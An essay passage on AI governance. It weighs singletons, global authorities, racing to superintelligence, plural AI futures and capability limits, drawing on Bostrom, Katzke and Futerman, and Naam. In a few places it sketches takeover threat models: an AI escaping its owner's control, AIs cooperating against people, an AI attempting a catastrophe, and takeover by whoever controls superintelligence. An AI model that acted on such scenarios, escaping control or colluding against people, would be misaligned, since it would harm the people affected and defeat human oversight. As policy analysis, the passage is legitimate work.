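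AI or another technology might produce a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, and policing within states wouldn't stop the states themselves from using it. A global institution could order states to disarm, carry out inspections, and perhaps keep some weapons in case anyone cheated. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would also suffice. He thinks waiting for a clear threat would be risky. The superpowers lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without eliminating it, and a new danger might leave only days to respond.

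Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim it is true. He also declines to say whether surveillance and global governance would be good overall. They could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

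Whether a singleton is worth seeking depends largely on whether people could recover from the disasters it might prevent or cause. Suppose a divided world has a 20 percent chance of devastation, and a singleton would remove this risk but bring a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. The singleton is the better choice if the two outcomes are equally bad, and the worse choice if tyranny is more than four times as bad. A civilisation that has lost 15 percent of its people can rebuild, but it could never recover from a permanent tyranny. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest against dangers that could cause extinction, a much higher threshold than the 15 percent loss in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

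### Bostrom's later proposals

Bostrom has not followed this argument with a plan for a world government. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors everywhere, including in rival countries. Foreigners who own part of the project would have less reason to fight it. Bostrom sees the existing arrangement as a rough version of this model, and says he is offering the model for comparison, not out of strong conviction.

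He argues that it would be fairer than a project run by the US government, because Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, while a national project that all Americans owned equally would have one of 0.96.

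But people can share a company's profits without sharing control of it. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom is also neutral between one company and several. In the one-company version, governments could help create a dominant producer by keeping chips from the company's competitors and letting it buy those competitors. The host government could still block the company's products or halt its research, so the company would not be a singleton unless it became stronger than that government.

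In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against the kind of indefinite AI ban that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now want nations to enforce. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and counts only the interests of people already alive. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it would give them only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. Counting future generations could change the answer completely, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

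In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. A company whose rivals are a week behind can't pause for six months by itself without being overtaken. People who want such a pause therefore have some reason to want one project far ahead, unless the leading projects can all agree to wait.

### A race that invites attack

Some American advocates want the United States and its allies to get far ahead by building superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons against it. The advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would do so only if it arrived too suddenly for rivals to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrence.

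A rival that believed this would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid such an attack. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or rivals might think they can still win, in which case the leader might lose. An AI able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its owner if it escaped control.

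They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 5, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. So a government that thinks it can control the AI and withstand an attack will not accept the argument for holding back.

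Inspections could help each side trust the other. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Their claim fits 2026 poorly, since the companies closest to superintelligence sell general models to the public and use the same data centres for research and for serving customers. Inspectors could easily find the data centres but would have more trouble finding out what the computers were doing.

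### Seizing a state from inside

Winning the race could also end democracy in the winning country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. Coup leaders and dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. Bostrom's 2025 paper notes that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work. A small group that controlled AGI might then need hardly anyone else's consent.

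Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to be fast and secret, like the Manhattan Project, with little chance for the public to object. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn about it while he was vice president.

Self-sufficient production makes the danger worse. A ruler who depends on people's work has some reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, as in Thompson's model of trade and theft, but loses that reason once machines make everything. Such a ruler would not be a singleton while other states could resist, but could use the whole country's resources to try to become one.

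### One AI or many

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) prefers a "Plural" world in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AI and no one is in charge. He rejects the idea that the way to be safe is to have the most trustworthy people build one perfect AI. He expects accidents and misuse, but says the printing press and the internet also brought both. He argues that the fear of concentrated power is based on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI is based largely on thought experiments.

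The history is a good reason to distrust a dictator with a superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against every kind of singleton, because the free societies Naam admires have governments that stop their citizens from raising private armies. These societies are plural under a common authority, as Bostrom's democratic world republic would be. A good record with past technologies also doesn't show that no future technology will, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. A reader, Rod Deyo, replied to Naam that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

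Suppose 20 developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of releasing an AI that tries to cause a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance that at least one releases such an AI is about 87 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a single developer. But if the other AIs can contain 99 percent of these attempts, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 2 percent. A sole AI that attempted one would have no equal to contain it. Many AIs are safer than one only if defence works well. They are more dangerous if one attack can do irreparable damage before anyone responds, or if the AIs cooperate against people.

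### Agreed limits on capability

Companies could also try to keep any AI from getting too far ahead of people. They might agree on limits on their systems' capabilities, and let a developer pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They would need a common measure of capability, which is hard to find when the leading models rank differently in different subjects.

A limit that worked would make one company's dominance less likely, because followers could catch up while the leader waited. But if each company could continue as soon as its own safeguards were ready, the first to qualify would get a new head start. A company could also cheat by keeping a stronger model for internal use.

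### When a safeguard becomes a singleton

Some of these measures would restrain a dominant agent and others would create one, depending mainly on whether anyone could still leave or resist.

| Measure | Effect on dominance by one company or state | Would it create a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies with owners in many countries | Makes it harder | No |
| Agreed limits that companies can abandon | Gives followers time to catch up | No |
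| Treaty with inspections that states can leave | Removes some of the pressure to race | No |
| World authority that can stop any AI project, including a government's | Prevents it | Possibly, if no state could resist |
| Race by one state or alliance for a decisive advantage | Aims at it | Yes, if the winner takes control |

A world authority over AI would not necessarily be a singleton. If states kept their armies and could withdraw, it would resemble existing international bodies and, like them, would struggle to stop a powerful member that broke the rules. To stop such a member, the authority would need its own force, or better AI than it allowed anyone else. It might then hold the decisive advantage it was supposed to prevent anyone from gaining.

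In 2026 every leading developer depended on a few suppliers, which made a less drastic option possible. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together cut off most new chips to a project that broke an agreement, without an army or a world government. They would have to keep acting together, though, and the cutoff would not work against a developer that learned to make its own chips.
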